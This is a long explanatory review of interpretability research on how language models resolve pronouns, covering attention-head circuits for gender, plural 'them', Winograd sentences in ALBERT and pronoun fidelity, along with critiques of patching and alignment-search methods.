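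This circuit is preliminary. The comparison sentence began "That person is a really great friend", which removes the name along with the gender, so some of the components may detect the presence of a name rather than its gender. The task also involves only one person, so the model has to find Dave's gender but doesn't have to choose an antecedent.

*Beyond Components* (2025) gives more direct evidence about gender. Its experiment swapped the directions in a model's activations associated with one gender for those associated with the other, and amplified them. For male prompts, the paper reports that the score for "he" minus the score for "she" went from about +2.5 to −42. The model had originally made "he" about 12 times as probable as "she" ($e^{2.5} \approx 12$), and the change made "she" about a billion billion times as probable as "he". This shows that the directions can control the pronoun.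 But a change this extreme pushes the model far outside its normal range, so it's a poor guide to how much the model relies on those directions in ordinary text.

Newer models don't seem to separate facts about gender from stereotypes. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, looked for the smallest circuits that recovered at least 80% of the behavior of Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B on gender tasks. In Llama, a circuit found with stereotyped prompts, such as "The nurse identifies as", fully reproduced the model's behavior on prompts such as "She identifies as". Switching off the individual neurons most responsible for stereotyped answers also made both models much worse at factual ones, such as using "she" for a woman. So when a component supplies an antecedent's gender for pronoun resolution, it may be supplying a fact about the word or a guess based on a stereotype.

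### "Them" or "her"

In September 2026, Dang and colleagues published the most detailed circuit for choosing among antecedents. They gave models openings such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", and versions with "bike" instead of "sister".

"Them" is a natural next word in the sister example, though "her" is also possible. It is odd in the bike example because people don't wave at bikes. To predict the next pronoun, the model has to settle whether it will refer to one person or to a group.

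The sentences draw on experiments with people. Koh and Clifton (2002) found that people more readily use a plural pronoun for two things of the same kind. After "Mary and her dog came to the shop", "She" is an easier way to continue than "They". Moxey and colleagues (2012) found that people also use a plural pronoun more readily when the two play similar parts in the events. Several studies since 1990 have found that people are less inclined to use one after "John with Mary" than after "John and Mary".

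Dang and colleagues first used about 350 openings to check whether models have the same preferences. The table shows the probability of the plural pronoun minus the probability of the singular one, calculated from their regression for characters of different genders.

| | Joined by "and" | Joined by "with" |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, David | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| Mary, her brother | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| Mary, her bike | −0.53 | −0.63 |

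The model shows both human preferences. A plural pronoun becomes less likely as the two things mentioned become less alike, and it is much less likely for two people joined by "with" than for two joined by "and". The choice between "with" and "and" makes little difference for Mary and her bike, presumably because the model was already unlikely to group them. For two people joined by "and", whether they are the same gender has no reliable effect.

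### Path patching

For the search inside the model, Dang and colleagues wrote 300 openings of the "sister" kind and 300 of the "bike" kind. They matched the two kinds in length so that each activation in one sentence had a counterpart in the other, and kept only the "sister" openings for which the model predicted the plural.

Ordinary patching replaces one activation and lets everything after it respond. If the prediction changes, the component matters, but it might matter only because a later head uses its output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues developed, isolates one route at a time. To test whether a head affects the output directly, researchers:

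1. run the model on the "sister" sentence and save its activations and the probability of "them";
2. run it on the "bike" sentence and save those activations too;
3. run the "sister" sentence again with the chosen head's output replaced by its "bike" version, while holding all later heads at the values saved in step 1;
4. measure how much the probability of "them" has changed.

Dang and colleagues express the change as a percentage of the original probability:

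$$M = 100 \times \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose "them" has a probability of 0.60. Ordinary patching of an early head lowers it to 0.30, so $M = -50\%$, but path patching lowers it only to 0.57, so $M = -5\%$. Most of this head's influence must then pass through later heads. To find out which, researchers can repeat the test with a particular later head as the destination. They feed the changed input to that head and let its new output affect the rest of the network. They can also choose whether the change reaches the later head's query, key or value. By repeating these tests, they can work backwards from the output one step at a time.

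### Three kinds of head

The main results come from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers of 16 heads. Only the attention in layer 23 had a direct effect on the pronoun, and heads 12 and 13 in that layer (L23H12 and L23H13) had the strongest effect. Dang and colleagues call them *pronoun selection heads* and compare them to name movers.

At the last word, "at", L23H12 attends to both Mary and the sister in the "sister" sentences, but more to the sister. In the "bike" sentences, it attends to Mary. L23H13 also attends to both women, and it strongly links "and" with "Mary". In both heads, the more the attention favored the second entity over the first, the more the model favored the plural, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. Like those in Schulz's comparison, these correlations combine the two kinds of sentence, so they could mostly reflect the overall difference between the "sister"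 and "bike" sentences.

Dang and colleagues then patched the parts of these heads separately. Replacing the query at "at" had no effect on the prediction, but replacing the keys and values at "sister" with those from "bike" made "them" much less likely. So the heads seem to search the same way in both sentences, and the pronoun depends on what they read at the second entity. The keys and values there were bound to differ somewhat because the word differs, so the query result is more informative. It suggests that earlier heads hadn't already identified a group and passed that information to "at" to guide the search.

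Working backwards again, Dang and colleagues looked for earlier heads that affect the values at "sister". Several heads in layers 15 to 21 do, and L17H9 has the strongest effect. From "at", it attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". In the bike sentence, its attention stops at "her", and if "with" replaces "and", almost none of its attention goes to the second entity. They call L17H9 a *plurality formation head* and suggest that it builds a representation of the group and sends it to the selection heads.

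The evidence for that last step has a gap. In a next-word model, the values at "sister" can depend only on what earlier layers wrote at "sister" or at the words before it. But the attention map shows what L17H9 does at the word "at", which comes later in the sentence, so whatever the head writes there can't change anything at "sister". It could change the queries of the selection heads, but patching the queries had no effect. So L17H9 responds differently to groups than to other pairs, and it influences the values, but the map doesn't show how it influences them.

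The third kind of head, L13H6, resembles the one in BERT. It attends from "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John", and when the researchers add "them" to the sentence, it attends from "them" to the whole phrase. They call it a *pronoun interpretation head* and propose that it keeps track of who is who. It accounts for around 25% of the difference in probability, so it has some influence on the prediction. But the evidence for "them" is only an attention map, which the researchers did not test with an intervention.

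A head like this also couldn't resolve the pronoun in the Paul and George sentence by itself, because a next-word model processes "he" before the deciding word. If L13H6 attended to George and the last word turned out to be "successful", a later component would have to correct the error.

### What the names of the heads leave open

"Plurality formation" describes a function, but the patching results support a weaker claim. Inserting activations from the "bike" sentence made "them" less likely, which shows that the original activations helped produce it. A stronger test would insert activations from "sister" sentences into "bike" sentences. If L17H9 carries a representation of a group, "them" should become more likely, even when the two sentences are about different people.

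Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, uses arithmetic and similar tasks to show that a head can appear to carry an instruction when it doesn't. In one case, removing five heads from a Qwen model damaged its answers to questions about adding times. Restoring one head's normal activity while the model processed the question repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, that head would seem to carry the instruction to add. But when Quirke copied its activation from an addition question into a subtraction question, the log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, while copying from another subtraction question raised it by 1.338. The head had carried over something general about the context, not the operation. None of the heads Quirke tested passed this transfer test, though the tests covered only some tasks and three models of 7 to 8 billion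 parameters.

In Qwen3-1.7B, each pair of heads shares one set of keys and values to save computation, so patching them can't separate one head's effect from its partner's.

Dang and colleagues found similar attention patterns with a second template ("Yesterday, John saw Mary and her sister and waved at") and in two other small models, Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 medium, so the result is somewhat less likely to be peculiar to one sentence or one model. But the templates are nearly the same, and every group is two members joined in a single phrase. In "John came to the store with Mary. They bought some milk", the members are apart, and the model would have to assemble the group in another way. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers usually find circuits using one narrow format, which leaves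 it unclear whether the model uses the same circuit when the same task appears in other formats.

The MLPs are the largest omission. Changing one MLP in a late layer strongly affected the probability of "them", but Dang and colleagues don't know what that MLP does. They also aren't certain that the heads they found are specific to coreference.

### Whether animacy is knowledge or a cue

A model that avoids "them" after "Mary and her bike" might be using the fact that bikes can't see anyone wave. Or it might have learned that "them" rarely has an antecedent that pairs a person's name with a word like "bike". That would be a cue in the wording, since it depends only on the kind of word.

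The model seems to treat "with" as a cue. Changing "Mary and David" to "Mary with David" produces a swing of 0.67 from the plural towards the singular in the table, even though John sees the same two people in both cases and could wave at both. People have this preference too, so it isn't a defect in the model, but it can't come from the situation alone.

The bike case is less clear, partly because Dang and colleagues deliberately chose verbs that don't suit objects, such as "waved at", "nodded at" and "laughed at". The model may therefore avoid "them" because a bike is unlike a person or because people don't wave at bikes. An opening such as "When John found Mary and her bike, he photographed" would help to separate these explanations, since John could photograph both.

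At least some models judge whether something is animate partly from context. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, gave models stories in which normally inanimate things are alive, such as a peanut in love. The models began to treat the peanut as animate, even when the context was very short, though they didn't adapt as fully as people do. This suggests that they combine what they have learned about a word with what the text says about the thing. They might still be using a fairly simple rule, such as treating anything that is in love as a person.

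The same method would work for plural pronouns. If the story began by explaining that Mary's bike could talk and liked to greet people, John might well wave at them both. A model that kept track of the story should then give "them" a higher probability, even though the words "Mary and her bike" hadn't changed. Patching could show whether L17H9 contributed to the increase.

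## Tracing the deciding word through Winograd sentences

The circuits for repeated names, gender and groups all start from people or things the text has already mentioned. In a Winograd sentence, the answer also depends on a deciding word that comes after the pronoun. In 2023, Yamakoshi and colleagues traced how that word affects the choice inside ALBERT, a masked-word model from 2020 closely related to BERT. This early work studied a model that GPT-4 had already overtaken, but there still seems to be no equally detailed account of how a newer model handles a Winograd sentence.

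### Four versions of each pair

The researchers took sentences from the original challenge and from the filtered version of WinoGrande, which contained only 1,361 intact pairs. They kept pairs in which both candidates come before the pronoun, the deciding word comes after it, and the verb shows whether the pronoun is singular or plural. They then edited the sentences by hand so that both sentences in a pair had the same number of tokens, as patching requires. This left 200 pairs, 162 of them from WinoGrande.

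Each pair appears in four versions. The table shows the versions of the phone call pair, with a second blank where the researchers hid the deciding word.

| Version | First sentence ends | Second sentence ends | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful | ___ wasn't available | The deciding word |
| Agreement | They tried to call George but ___ weren't ___ | ___ wasn't ___ | The number of the verb |
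| Both | They tried to call George but ___ weren't successful | ___ wasn't available | Either one |
| Synonyms | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't accessible | ___ wasn't available | The answer is George both times |

The agreement version requires no knowledge of what a phone call is, because "weren't" takes a plural subject and "they" is the only plural candidate.

### A measure of influence

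The researchers patched activations from one sentence of a pair into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved. The preference is the probability of the right name in the blank divided by the probability of the wrong one. The effect is the *odds ratio*, the preference before the replacement divided by the preference after it:

$$E = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{right}) \,/\, P_{\text{before}}(\text{wrong})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{right}) \,/\, P_{\text{after}}(\text{wrong})}$$

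Suppose the model gives George a probability of 0.6 and Paul 0.2 in the "available" sentence, and other words share the rest. Replacing one activation with its counterpart from the "successful" sentence changes these to 0.25 and 0.5. The preference for George was 3 and is now 0.5, so

$$E = \frac{0.6 / 0.2}{0.25 / 0.5} = \frac{3}{0.5} = 6$$

The replacement has changed the preference sixfold, which is an effect of $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$ on a logarithmic scale. An activation that makes no difference scores zero, and one that was pushing the model towards the wrong name scores below zero. For each pair, the researchers averaged the effects of patching in both directions.

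The ratio depends only on the relative probabilities of the two names. If the probabilities were 0.0006 and 0.0002 and became 0.00025 and 0.0005, the effect would again be six, even though both names would be very unlikely. Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the measure vulnerable to noise when both names are improbable.

### How many pairs the models solved

Before looking inside ALBERT, the researchers compared it with other models, none of which had extra training on schemas. The figures below are pair scores from 2023, in percent.

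| | Context | Agreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest BERT | 15.5 | 81.5 | 80.5 |
| Largest RoBERTa | 12.5 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| Largest ALBERT | 31.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4 | 51.0 | | |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 67.3 | | |
| People | 94.1 | | |

ALBERT solved 63 of the 200 context pairs. In another 100, the deciding word shifted ALBERT's preference in the right direction without reversing it. For instance, a model might rate Paul ten times as probable as George with "successful" but only twice as probable with "available". The shift toward George is correct, but the model still chooses Paul both times.

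The gap between GPT-4 and people depends heavily on the scoring. When sentences are scored individually, GPT-4 got 82% right with step-by-step reasoning and people got 87%, a gap of five points. When they are scored in pairs, the gap is 27 points. A pair score can't exceed a sentence score calculated from the same answers, so people's pair score of 94.1% must come from pooling the roughly 20 answers to each sentence, which hides individual mistakes. If the researchers also pooled GPT-4's 50 answers to each question, its lower pair score suggests that it repeatedly got the same sentences wrong.

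### From the deciding word to the blank

The main analysis covers pairs that ALBERT solved in both the context and agreement versions. The reported statistics have 57 degrees of freedom, which implies 58 pairs.

First, the researchers replaced the whole vector at one position in one layer. ALBERT has 12 layers, which the paper numbers from 0. In the early layers, replacing the vector at the deciding word greatly changed the model's preference, but the effect began to fade around layer 9. Replacements at the blank affected the preference from layer 6, those at the remaining words from layer 7, and those at the candidates' names from layer 9. So the information that distinguishes "successful" from "available" starts at that word and later spreads through the sentence.

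In one example sentence, replacements had an early effect at the phrase "tried to call" and at a comma. The comma adds nothing to the meaning, but Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that the model uses it as a neutral place to collect information about the phrase. The effect at "tried to call" matters more for the idea of a situation model, because that phrase makes success and availability relevant. But this is only one sentence, and information can reach a position without the model combining it with the word there.

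The researchers then looked at individual attention heads. Unlike most transformers, ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so its head 8 is the same head throughout, applied to different inputs. The researchers could therefore follow 64 heads through the network instead of treating 768 separately.

For 23 heads, replacing the head's output had a statistically significant effect in at least one layer and position, and for 11 of them the effect passed a much stricter threshold. The researchers also replaced queries, keys and values separately. The table gives the main evidence for the five heads in their proposed route.

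| Head | What they replaced | Layer | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Value at the deciding word | 10 | Copies information from the deciding word to other positions |
| 11 | Value at the deciding word | 6 | The same |
| 45 | Output at the candidates' names | 8 | Brings the information to the names |
| 53 | Output at the candidates' names | 11 | The same |
| 60 | Key at the candidates' names | 11 | Lets the blank pick out one of the names |

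On this account, heads 8 and 11 spread information from "available" to positions such as the comma. Heads 45 and 53 bring it to "Paul" and "George", and head 60 then attends from the blank to the name that fits. Because the deciding word has changed the keys at the names, a similar query from the blank can match George in one sentence and Paul in the other. Dang and colleagues later found a comparable effect for plural pronouns: changing the key and value at the second person or thing mentioned altered the prediction.

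The layers don't fit this order neatly. Head 8's listed effect comes two layers after that of head 45, which is supposed to pass on head 8's information. The order could still be right, because head 11 acts earlier and head 8 also had an effect around layer 8 in the example sentence. Head 53 is harder to explain. If layer 11 is the last layer, as the paper states, anything written at the names there comes too late to reach the blank, so replacing it should have had no effect. The layer number may be wrong.

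The route is therefore reconstructed from separate measurements of each head. These measurements show that the heads matter at certain positions, but not that head 45 reads what head 8 wrote. Path patching could test each link, and Dang and colleagues used it to test some of theirs.

### The direct route for agreement

When the verb's number (singular or plural) determines the answer, the information takes a shorter path. Replacements have the largest effect at the verb and, from about layer 7, at the blank. Head 8 is involved here too, but it seems mainly to carry information directly from the verb to the blank. In the context version, replacements at the names still have a larger effect than those at the blank as late as layer 11.

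With both cues available, the blank dominated from the same layer as with agreement alone. ALBERT's score also stayed at 88.5%. So when grammar was enough, the deciding word seems to have added little.

The largest RoBERTa model showed a similar contrast between the two routes, but the smaller models did not. In the smaller models, information also passed from the deciding word to the blank, but without the same detour through the names and the rest of the sentence. This fits the idea that the detour helps, though the best ALBERT model differs from the small models in many other ways.

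Yamakoshi and colleagues see the detour as a possible sign that the model is building a rudimentary situation model, because it has to combine "available" with the rest of the sentence. There are simpler explanations for part of the difference. The verb comes right after the blank, while the deciding word is usually further away, so distance may affect the route. Agreement also depends on a single grammatical feature, singular or plural, and the verb's form shows which one fits the blank. "Available" shares no such feature with "George". Any cue that depends on word meaning, even a plain association between two words, might need to reach the names.

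### What the synonyms rule out

Replacing activations could disturb a model simply because they come from a different sentence. The synonym pairs test for this. "Accessible" and "available" are different words, but both point to George, and exchanging their activations had no significant effect in any layer. The effects in the context pairs therefore don't come from patching itself or sensitivity to the exact word regardless of its meaning.

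The control is less demanding than it looks, because when a model already treats the two words alike, replacing some of its activations can reveal hardly any difference. If the researchers replaced every activation, the model would give exactly the preference it has for the other sentence. Suppose it prefers George by 4 to 1 with "available" and by 3.8 to 1 with "accessible". Replacing every activation would then change the preference by a factor of only 1.05.

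Synonyms also tend to share associations. A model that prefers "pie" to "boat" before "was tasty" would probably do the same before "was delicious", without using the rest of the sentence in either case. It would pass the synonym control while relying on the kind of association that can solve some Winograd schemas.

### Pies, boats and situation models

Yamakoshi and colleagues themselves raise the problem with the pie and boat examples. If ALBERT fills the blank in "___ was tasty" with "pie" whatever comes before it, the attention heads they found might carry only an association between "tasty" and "pie", not information about the situation the sentence describes.

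They tested this in an appendix by comparing the vector of each deciding word with the vectors of the two candidates, before the first layer had combined any information from the sentence. If "tasty" is closer to "pie", this method picks the pie. It solved 15.5% of the 200 pairs with one measure of similarity and 16.5% with another. Of the 63 pairs that ALBERT solved, the similarity method solved 9 or 10 (14% to 16%). So ALBERT did not do noticeably better on the pairs that the similarity method solved, which is good evidence against this shortcut.

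The test would miss other shortcuts. One pair reads "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until the ___ was empty", with "full" as the alternative. "The bottle was empty" and "the cup was full" could be familiar phrases even if the separate words aren't unusually similar. In the Paul and George pair, neither "successful" nor "available" has much to do with either name, but a program could still link whoever "tried to" do something with "wasn't successful", as the older search program did.

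A closer control would keep the deciding word in its usual place but let word association alone settle the pronoun. Researchers could write pairs of sentences in which "tasty" or "leaky" determines whether the pronoun refers to a pie or a boat, and the rest of the sentence is irrelevant. If heads 8, 11, 45, 53 and 60 also carried the answer in these sentences, the circuit would be a general route for matching a description to a noun. If information no longer passed through the rest of the sentence, the case for a situation model would be stronger.

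The main analysis is also limited to the 58 pairs that ALBERT solved, which are 29% of the 200 in the collection. This limit makes sense for finding out how ALBERT succeeds, but ALBERT may have solved a few of the 58 by luck. In 37 of the 200 pairs, the deciding word failed to move the preference in the right direction, and whatever caused that could also have moved some preferences the right way. Yamakoshi and colleagues do report similar effects in pairs where the deciding word helped without reversing the choice, so the general pattern doesn't depend entirely on the solved pairs.

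Yamakoshi and colleagues are cautious about the conclusion. Their published abstract refers to a pathway through which situation models "may be constructed". They also point out that a reader can't work out every fact about a situation in advance, so any model of it must leave facts out until they become relevant. An extremely small situation model might be enough to choose between Paul and George. But the smaller the model, the harder it is to distinguish from a learned pattern about trying and succeeding. The circuit shows that ALBERT carries the meaning of the deciding word to the candidates before choosing, but it doesn't show whether the information that reaches them describes a failed phone call.

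### Heads that cooperate or duplicate each other

Replacing one activation at a time can overstate or understate the effects of individual heads. Suppose heads A and B must both carry "available" for the model to choose George. Replacing either one removes the whole preference, so each seems responsible for all of it, and their effects add up to twice the total. If either head alone is enough, replacing one does nothing, much as backup heads hid the importance of GPT-2's name movers.

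Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The count of 23 heads could include some that matter only in combination and leave out others whose work different heads can take over. Testing every combination of the 64 heads in each layer would take $2^{64}$ experiments per layer, so researchers need methods for finding information spread over several components.

For the repeated-names task, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) searched layer 8, where earlier researchers had singled out two heads, for information about the order of the names. When the search was limited to any one head, swapping the information found there produced the predicted answer 0% of the time. The swap worked only when the search covered several heads. If information about two names is this spread out in such a simple task, assigning one role to each of five ALBERT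 heads may oversimplify what they do.

Replacing the outputs of all of ALBERT's attention heads up to a given layer largely reproduced the effects of replacing whole vectors, which supports the researchers' focus on attention as the way information travels. The experiment doesn't show how the parts of each layer that work on one position at a time change the information once it arrives, so those parts could matter too.

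### Whether larger models use the same route

A next-word model like GPT-4 can't use ALBERT's route in the same form, because "available" comes after "Paul" and "George" and so can't change the model's vectors at those names. The model would have to combine the names with the deciding word at "available" or later, perhaps when a question repeats the names. GPT-4's better scores therefore don't suggest that it has a larger version of ALBERT's circuit.

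No one seems to have published an equivalent trace of the deciding word in a larger model. The closest study is *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025). One of its tasks used sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by "The pronoun she refers to the". The doctor has too many apples, but a gender stereotype favors the nurse as the answer. The study selected sentences of this type that Llama-3-8B got wrong because of the stereotype, so its circuit is for a biased mistake, while ALBERT's is for a correct answer.

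Haklay and colleagues' method addresses a problem that would affect any Winograd circuit. Earlier automated searches gave each connection between components one score for the whole sentence. If a connection pushes the model towards the doctor at one word and equally strongly towards the nurse at another, its total is zero and the search discards it. On the repeated-names task in GPT-2 small, allowing such cancellations changed 17.1% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, while running the same method on different samples changed 3.9%. When Haklay and colleagues scored each position separately, they could reproduce the models' answers with much smaller circuits. However, they were testing the method and didn't give a sequence of steps like the one proposed for ALBERT.

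Other recent experiments suggest that larger models differ in how they use available information. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) studied decisions that depend on a condition the prompt leaves unstated. The experiment copied an activation from a prompt that stated the condition into one that didn't. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the gap in log probability between the right answer and a tempting shortcut from 1.40 to 7.78, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the shortcut by about 590. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had no measurable effect, even though a probe could detect the condition in that model's activations with 88% accuracy.

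A model could likewise represent an unstated fact about a phone call without using it to choose between Paul and George. But the failed intervention isn't conclusive, because it changed only one layer and GPT-OSS-20B may have kept a copy of the information elsewhere.

Comparing vectors can also miss information that a model uses. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tested words with more than one meaning in three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The vectors for different meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and became more alike again in the late ones. Yet they found by patching that the small differences left in the late layers determined the next word. Something similar might explain why Schulz's measure of French and English preferences dropped to about zero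 in the last layer. The preference could still have been there in a form that comparing vectors didn't reveal.

### Mary's daughter and Mary's tutor

In other sentences, the deciding word comes before the pronoun. In "Mary asked her daughter Sally if she understood the assignment", readers take "she" to be Sally. If "tutor" replaces "daughter", they prefer Mary, because a tutor can judge whether Mary has understood. Readers seem to work out who has the information being asked for, which psychologists call *perspective inference*. A next-word model can already use "tutor" when it processes "she", so these sentences suit patching experiments on such models better than the one about Paul and George.

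Simovic and Chambers (2023), in *The Pragmatics of Characters' Mental Perspectives in Pronominal Reference Resolution*, asked 54 people about sentences with "told" and "asked", and nearly everyone took the pronoun to mean the person whose knowledge was at issue. *Perspective Reasoning as a Determinant of Entities' Prominence in Discourse* (Simovic and Chambers, 2026) extended this with further experiments. The table shows how often people chose the subject.

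| Sentence | Chose the subject |
|---|---|
| Madeline told Anna that she remembers when the lecture starts | 99.8% |
| Madeline asked Anna if she remembers when the lecture starts | 0.2% |
| Stella told Emily that she could have another slice of cake | 4.2% |
| Stella asked Emily if she could have another slice of cake | 91.4% |
| Max asked his son Gerald if he understood the assignment correctly | 12.5% |
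| Max asked his tutor Gerald if he understood the assignment correctly | 85.8% |

A rule that links "told" with the subject and "asked" with the object would get the two sentences about cake wrong. People's choices also don't simply follow how often writers use each pattern. In a large collection of fiction, the pronoun after "asked" referred to the object 88.5% of the time, and 72.8% of the time when the clause contained a word like "could" or "should". Those frequencies favor Emily as "she" in the question about cake, but people overwhelmingly chose Stella. The fiction examples covered many kinds of questions, though, and requests for permission alone might show a different pattern.

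Leon Villagra, Simovic and Chambers (2025), in *The emergence of flexible perspective reasoning in large language models*, compared language models with people on the daughter and tutor sentences. They identified the layers whose activations affected the models' choices, then altered those activations to test for causation. This goes beyond showing that a model gives the expected answer. But the published abstract doesn't name the models or layers or give effect sizes, so readers can't tell from it how closely the models matched people or how much effect the interventions had.

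How the model's choice changes also matters. If altering a layer made the model choose randomly, the layer might be important for reading the sentence at all. An activation from the "tutor" sentence that moved the choice from Sally to Mary in the "daughter" sentence would be better evidence for perspective inference. Even that shift could come from an association, because texts probably mention students who don't understand assignments more often than tutors who don't. To separate inference from association, the story could begin by explaining that Sally is helping her mother with an evening course. Mary would then be the likelier person to have misunderstood, even though "daughter" would stay in the sentence.

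Leon Villagra and colleagues also tested models at different stages of training to see when a preference for subjects and the more flexible inferences each appeared. If the inferences came much later, it would be harder to explain both as one simple habit, but the abstract doesn't report the timing. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to stories about a moved object, using saved versions of the OLMo 2 and Pythia models. It tests whether models can tell where a character who was absent thinks the object is, and where the character who moved it thinks it is. The second question requires tracking the events but not a false belief. Larger OLMo 2 models answered the false-belief questions more accurately. Asking both kinds of question about Mary and her tutor could show whether a model learns who knows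 what before it uses that knowledge to interpret "she".

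## Competing mechanisms when two people take different pronouns

When a text mentions two people who take different pronouns, a writer has to remember which pronoun belongs to whom. Suppose the passage about the technician begins "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day" and then says that a customer feels energetic because "she had slept deeply". The correct pronoun for the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair" is still "they".

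Reusing each person's pronoun in this way is called *pronoun fidelity*. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) introduced the task with RUFF, a dataset of over five million short passages about people in 60 occupations. They tested 37 model versions with up to 70 billion parameters, which had to choose between "he", "she", "they" and "xe", a newly coined gender-neutral pronoun. Adding one sentence about a second person with a different pronoun lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Two people tried 600 of the passages, and each got 99.8% right.

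Next-word models got worse with each added sentence about the second person. With five such sentences, the largest Llama 2 model was right 37% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Masked-word models did worst with one added sentence and partly recovered as more were added.

Gautam and colleagues also sorted the errors. In some, the model repeated the customer's pronoun. In others, it used the pronoun it would have chosen for a technician without any context. These two kinds made up 74% to 93% of the errors that could be told apart, and most models made more of the first kind. But errors don't show how a model produces its right answers. The first pronoun in every RUFF passage is the correct one, so a program that copied it would score 100% without tracking who each pronoun refers to. Gautam later found that training on step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy, though models trained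 this way also do worse once a second person appears.

### Three possible mechanisms

In June 2026, Trinley and colleagues published the first study of what happens inside models during this task. They tested ten open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. The models received each passage as a multiple-choice question with the options "he", "she" and "they". On average, they got 79% right when the passage was only about the technician and 58% right when it included a second person. The study considers three mechanisms that could supply the pronoun:

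| Mechanism | What the model uses | Answer for the technician |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | The pronoun the text has paired with this person | they |
| Recency | The latest pronoun in the text | she |
| Stereotype | The pronoun the model associates with the occupation | he |

Recency is a surface cue that may also have influenced earlier models in the implicit causality experiments. The stereotype attached to the word "technician" is also a cue of this kind, because it doesn't depend on what the text says about this particular technician.

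The researchers identified each model's stereotypes by giving it only the final sentence and recording which pronoun it chose. OLMo-1B and Qwen-7B chose "he" for nearly every occupation, which looks more like a general preference for "he" than a set of stereotypes. OLMo-7B chose "she" for engineers and surgeons but "he" for carpenters and plumbers.

The researchers then built three datasets of 14,400 examples, each pairing a *base* passage with a *source* passage. They ran a model on both passages and transplanted part of an activation from the source run into the base run. In each dataset, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source and the third predicts a different one. For instance, if the source mentions only a technician who takes "she", binding and recency predict "she" but stereotype predicts "he". If the transplant changes the model's answer for the base to "he", it seems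 to have carried the stereotype.

The printed examples leave some doubt about how well this works. Both passages in each pair are about a technician, so they share a stereotype, and swapping it between them should change nothing. Two of the source passages contain only the technician's pronoun, even though recency is supposed to predict a different pronoun. The full datasets may avoid these problems.

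### Transplanting part of an activation

Ordinary patching replaces a whole activation, which may hold the technician's pronoun, the customer's pronoun and the stereotype mixed together in the same numbers. *Distributed alignment search* is a method for separating them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain it with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. The network stores the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ in two neurons, but mixes them by a rotation of 20 degrees:

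$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

It answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. For the inputs (1, 1) the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the answer is "true". For (0, 1) they hold −0.34 and 0.94, and the answer is "false".

Suppose a researcher wants to transplant only the first input from (1, 1) into (0, 1). The result should be "true", since both inputs would then be 1. But copying the first neuron's value gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, which is still "false", because that neuron also holds part of the second input. If the researcher first rotates the two neuron values back by 20 degrees, they become $x_1$ and $x_2$. Copying $x_1$ and then restoring the rotation gives 1.88, which is "true".

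In a language model, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, so the method learns one by trial and adjustment. With $R$ for the rotation, the new activation is

$$h' = R^{-1}\left[(1 - m) \odot R h_{\text{base}} + m \odot R h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

Here $m$ is a list with a 1 for each rotated number taken from the source and a 0 for each kept from the base, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Training adjusts $R$ until the transplant produces the answer the hypothesis predicts. Trinley and colleagues used a later version that also learns how many numbers to transplant. The transplanted numbers make up a *subspace* of the activation.

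The measure of success is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of transplants after which the model outputs the predicted answer. If binding predicts "she" for 100 transplants and the model outputs "she" after 78 of them, the accuracy is 0.78. Random choice among three pronouns would give about 0.33.

Trinley and colleagues searched every second layer of six of the models for each mechanism. The best layers scored 0.62 to 1.00 for binding, 0.64 to 1.00 for recency and 0.60 to 0.90 for stereotype. The search combined the three datasets, so a subspace for one mechanism could score well on items where another mechanism predicted the same pronoun.

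The separate datasets, each designed to isolate one mechanism, only partly resolved this. Across six models and three datasets, the intended mechanism scored highest in just 10 of 18 cases. Testing each learned rotation on all three datasets gave a clearer result. Gemma-9B's recency rotation scored 0.99 on the recency dataset and 0.00 on the stereotype dataset, but the rotations for binding and stereotype tended to score high or low on the same datasets. So recency seems to have its own subspace in most of these models, while the other two overlap.

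A successful transplant doesn't establish what the subspace represents. In one experiment by Geiger and colleagues, a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal", actually held the identities of the two words, and the network computed the relation from them later. A subspace that seems to encode binding might likewise hold "technician" and "they" without encoding the link between them.

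The method also depends on allowing only simple transformations such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how flexible the transformations are. They reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the repeated-names task with language models whose weights were still random. Their proof doesn't apply to rotations, which aren't flexible enough, so it doesn't directly undermine the pronoun results.

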